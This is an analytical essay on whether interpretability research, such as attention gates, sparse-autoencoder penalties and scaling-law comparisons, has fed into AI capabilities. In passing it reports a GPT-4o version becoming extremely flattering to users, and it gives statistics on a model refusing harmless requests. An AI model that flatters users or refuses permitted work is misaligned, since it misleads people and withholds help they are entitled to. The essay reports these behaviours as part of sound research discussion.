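In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford argued that the field deserves more credit than it gets for improving models. He wrote the essay for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised. His earliest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of tracing a network's decisions to find an image classifier that set a record. He also lists register tokens, which improved networks that process images, and the H3 architecture.

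Potts answers the Bitter Lesson with the history of how transformers represent word position. Early transformers gave each position in the text its own fixed code. Researchers found the limits of this method by studying what models had learned, and replaced it with schemes that extend to much longer texts. Adding compute to the old scheme would not have been enough, and the new schemes contain no special human knowledge about language.

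His definition of interpretability includes informal analysis guided by intuition, so muP and much of ordinary machine learning would count. That makes his claim easier to defend, but less informative about research that reverse-engineers circuits. He also wants the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and to depend less on AI safety for its purpose. He admits he has no safety success to cite. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuits to find or fix the problem.

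The study of attention sinks has come closest to changing a large developer's recipe. An attention head turns its scores into shares that add up to 1, so even when no token is useful, its attention has to go somewhere. Much of it usually goes to the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active.

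They added a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token and multiplies by the head's output. This lets the model switch off a head that has nothing to contribute. With the most detailed version of the gate, the first token's share of attention fell to 4.8%.

A simpler version, with a single number for each head, added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 6.03 to 5.79, a fall in loss of about 0.04. Adding experts with 400 million parameters instead lowered perplexity only to 5.96. The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, an ordinary 48-layer model diverged, while the gated model trained normally and beat the best ungated one.

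Under the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, which ignores the floor on loss, a fall from 6.03 to 5.79 is equivalent to using about 1.6 times the compute. But in the study's longest run, with 1.7 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, the fall was only from 6.18 to 6.13, equivalent to about 1.1 times the compute. This suggests that 1.6 is a generous estimate, though it doesn't prove that the gain shrinks with scale, because the two models differ in design as well as in length of training.

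Removing the sink also explains little of the improvement in loss. When all the heads shared one set of gate values, 30.1% of attention still went to the first token, yet the model kept about 85% of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's non-linearity, which lets the layer compute more kinds of functions. The sink may matter more for long texts. After the team extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens, well beyond their training length, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ordinary model scored 31.7.

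The gate is in the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5, according to *What Broke & Why*. If that is right, an analysis of what attention heads do reached a major developer's model in less than two years. This is still a weak example of spillover from interpretability, because the team set out to compare gates, a familiar engineering device, and found the effect on the sink during the analysis. They also did not do the work for safety. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) warns that the published tests cover neither the designs nor the text lengths that companies now deploy.

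### Training on a model's features

Alibaba has also tried mechanistic interpretability tools. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by its Qwen team, describes sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this text is Chinese".

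The team used them on a common fault, models slipping into another language mid-answer. They found that the feature for the wrong language rises in the tokens just before the slip. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty to the loss whenever that feature exceeded its normal level. The share of answers with stray Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in an 8-billion-parameter model. General ability was roughly unchanged, though the larger model lost two points on MMLU and gained about as many on programming.

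For reinforcement learning, the team first tried to use features to produce better answers. This failed because strengthening a feature doesn't make a chain of reasoning correct and can make the writing less natural. They then strengthened a feature linked to repetition to make the model repeat text endlessly, which it rarely does otherwise. Using these answers as examples of what to avoid helped the team remove the fault.

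In a third experiment, aimed at safety, the team found features associated with harmful requests, generated examples that activated them, and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 4,000 of these and 4,000 real ones. Its safety score was 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real examples and 78.75% for 120,000. The score averages two kinds of error, and the whole gain over 8,000 real examples came from making the model more useful, as refusals of harmless requests fell from 34.5% to 20.5%. Attacks succeeded slightly more often, in 24% of attempts instead of 22%.

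All these experiments fine-tuned public base models, so they don't establish that Alibaba trains its products this way. They do show a developer using interpretability as a training tool. Goodfire promotes a similar idea, which it calls intentional design, in which interpretability shows where training is taking a model and Goodfire's algorithms let developers steer it. The company describes this work as very early and has a commercial interest in it.

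### Measuring the overlap with capabilities

People who think safety and capabilities can be separated have proposed measuring the separation. In one forum exchange, a commenter suggested recording general ability and a safety measure before and after each change. The commenter also challenged others to name one major advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and the only example anyone offered was Hyena.

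*Safetywashing* applies a related test to benchmarks. The paper combined the scores of 24 base models and 22 chat models on 14 tests of general ability into the single weighted average that best captures how the models differ. This capabilities score explained just over 70% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute. The paper then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with this score.

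| Benchmark (chat models) | Correlation with general capabilities |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, avoiding common falsehoods | 0.83 |
| ETHICS, moral judgement | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI, avoiding power-seeking in games | 0.46 |
| Resisting sycophancy | −0.73 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.87 |

A positive number means that more capable models do better on the safety test. Progress on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence of progress in safety research, because ordinary scaling would have produced it. The researchers recommend working on problems that scaling won't solve and developing methods that make safety improve as models scale.

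The test evaluates benchmarks rather than findings, and scores on a benchmark can rise with capabilities even if the research it measures contributes nothing to them. To apply the same method to a finding, a team could train two small models, one with the finding and one without, and see which scores change. This would detect a direct improvement such as the gate, but not an idea that somebody else turns into a method years later, as happened with muP and Muon.

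### The argument from scaling laws

The case for expecting interpretability to follow the same path as scaling laws has four steps:

1. Researchers with safety motives produced a general account of how training works.
2. Developers could use the account to choose better training runs and to justify larger ones.
3. Developers used it for those purposes, whatever the researchers had intended.
4. Interpretability findings about training are also general accounts of how training works, so developers will use them too.

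The first three steps are fairly well supported, with two caveats. The 2020 advice on how to split compute was wrong, and the charge that the scaling team sped up AI rests more on GPT-3 than on the published formulas. The fourth step is weaker because accounts of training differ on how much a developer can do. People who reject the comparison can point to five differences.

**Whether research predicts loss, the number that developers try to lower, matters less for its adoption than it seems.** Scaling laws predict loss, while induction heads and learning coefficients do not. But developers adopted the muP rules, which describe how far activations move, and Muon, which came from a way of measuring weight updates. The theories that explain power laws are entirely about loss, yet nobody is known to have changed a large training run because of them.

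**Scaling laws identify specific settings to change.** Developers can use them to choose how many parameters and tokens to use, and muP and Muon are just as specific. A circuit diagram doesn't identify anything a training team can adjust. This is the best-supported difference between scaling research and interpretability, but it may be temporary. Induction heads gave developers no setting to change in 2022, but the H3 team still derived a design goal from them within the year.

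Small training runs can test both scaling laws and interpretability findings with little compute, and most interpretability findings come from models with a few million parameters. But not all results hold in larger models. Developers can extrapolate loss from small runs, while estimates of the learning coefficient were not stable in a model with a billion parameters. Training teams have much less reason to trust a result that might not hold at the next size.

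OpenAI could act on the scaling laws at once by training GPT-3. That advantage no longer separates scaling research from interpretability, because Anthropic and Alibaba both do interpretability research and train large models. Anthropic's paper on repeated data includes both advice for training teams and an analysis of induction heads. Jordan had no large training run of his own, but Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon nine months after he introduced it.

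Scaling laws become more valuable as companies spend more, and they also encourage that spending. A gate or a better attention layer gives only a one-time gain, and a company seems unlikely to raise its budget a hundredfold because of a circuit. If interpretability ever increases spending that much, it will probably be by making models reliable enough for customers to trust them with more work. That increase would come from the safety benefit itself, so a rule about publishing training tricks would not prevent it.

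### Which findings developers adopted

The table compares the main training findings on these five points. The last column lists known uses in models that a company trained for purposes beyond testing the finding.

| Finding | Predicts loss | Setting it names | Held up in larger runs | Researchers had a large run | Value grows with spending | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws, 2020 | yes | model size, tokens | trend yes, split no | yes | yes | GPT-3 |
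| Corrected split, 2022 | yes | model size, tokens | yes | yes | yes | Llama, Gemini |
| muP, 2022 | no | learning rates, starting weights | yes, to 6.7 billion parameters | yes | slightly | Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM |
| Muon, 2024 | no | update rule | yes | no | disputed | Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Attention gate, 2025 | no | gate on each head | yes, to 15 billion parameters | yes | unclear | Qwen3.5 |
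| Value of repeated text, 2022 to 2023 | yes | number of passes | yes, to 8.7 billion parameters | some | yes, as text runs short | not documented |
| Penalty on language features, 2026 | no | extra term in fine-tuning | weaker at 8 billion parameters | yes | no | none known |
| Data weights from susceptibilities, 2026 | no | weight of each token in the loss | untested | no | unknown | none known |
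| Induction heads, 2022 | no | none | partly | yes | no | none known |
| Explanations of power laws | yes | none that was new | partly | some | no | none known |
| Learning coefficient | no | none | no | no | unknown | none known |

Predicting loss made no visible difference to adoption. Developers adopted two of the four findings that predict loss and three of the seven that don't. Naming a setting is more closely associated with adoption, as developers adopted five of the eight findings that name one and none of the other three. Access to a large run is almost as closely associated, as they adopted four of the six findings whose researchers clearly had it and one of the remaining five.

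The first interpretability findings to spill over should therefore be those that identify something a training team can measure and the setting that controls it. They will probably come from a company that trains large models. Work on which training text builds which structure in a model is a good candidate, because a developer can change a token's weight as easily as a learning rate. Wang and Murfet have already done this, though only in small models. Changes to attention and extra terms in fine-tuning are further along. Descriptions of individual circuits and of stages in training should spill over last.

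This test would make Hobbhahn and Chan's advice easier to follow. A researcher can check whether a result specifies a setting and whether its benefit grew or shrank between two model sizes, but can't estimate how much the result will help alignment relative to capabilities. A result that specifies a setting and helps larger models more deserves a private reading before publication. Most interpretability papers wouldn't meet both conditions and could be published without delay.

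### Weaknesses in the inference

Eleven findings are a small sample. Even if naming a setting had no influence on adoption, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that all five adopted findings were among the eight that name a setting. The bigger problem is that the sample is biased. Scaling laws, muP and Muon are famous because companies adopted them, so a list of famous methods leaves out the failures. The many forgotten optimizers that Jordan complained about also all named exactly what to change. Naming a setting may be close to necessary for adoption, but most findings that do so are probably never adopted.

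The classification also benefits from hindsight. In 2020 the mathematics behind muP concerned networks of infinite width, and few readers would have called it a recipe. David Carlson's version of the Muon update went nine years without a good enough implementation. A fair test would be to classify today's findings now and check the classifications in several years. Either of two outcomes would count against the prediction. A developer might change a large training run because of a circuit alone, or developers might keep ignoring data weights despite strong results at large scale.

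Secrecy is a harder problem, because the known uses lean towards companies that publish their training recipes, such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Meta, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less. If Anthropic had used an interpretability finding to improve Claude, outsiders would probably see the finding but not its use. The claim that interpretability has had almost no effect and the prediction about what will spill over first therefore both depend on what companies choose to disclose.

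Commenters disagree about the incentives inside these companies. One commenter in the 2023 debate guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team feels substantial pressure to produce insights that help the rest of the company. Another expected the team to choose its own directions, with any influence coming through hiring and culture. In a discussion of *a rocket interpretability analogy*, a commenter thought that capabilities explain only a small part of why interpretability is popular and well funded. None of them offered evidence from inside a laboratory. The Qwen team's work shows that interpretability research can aim at capabilities without such pressure, since the team presented its tools from the start as a way to improve models.
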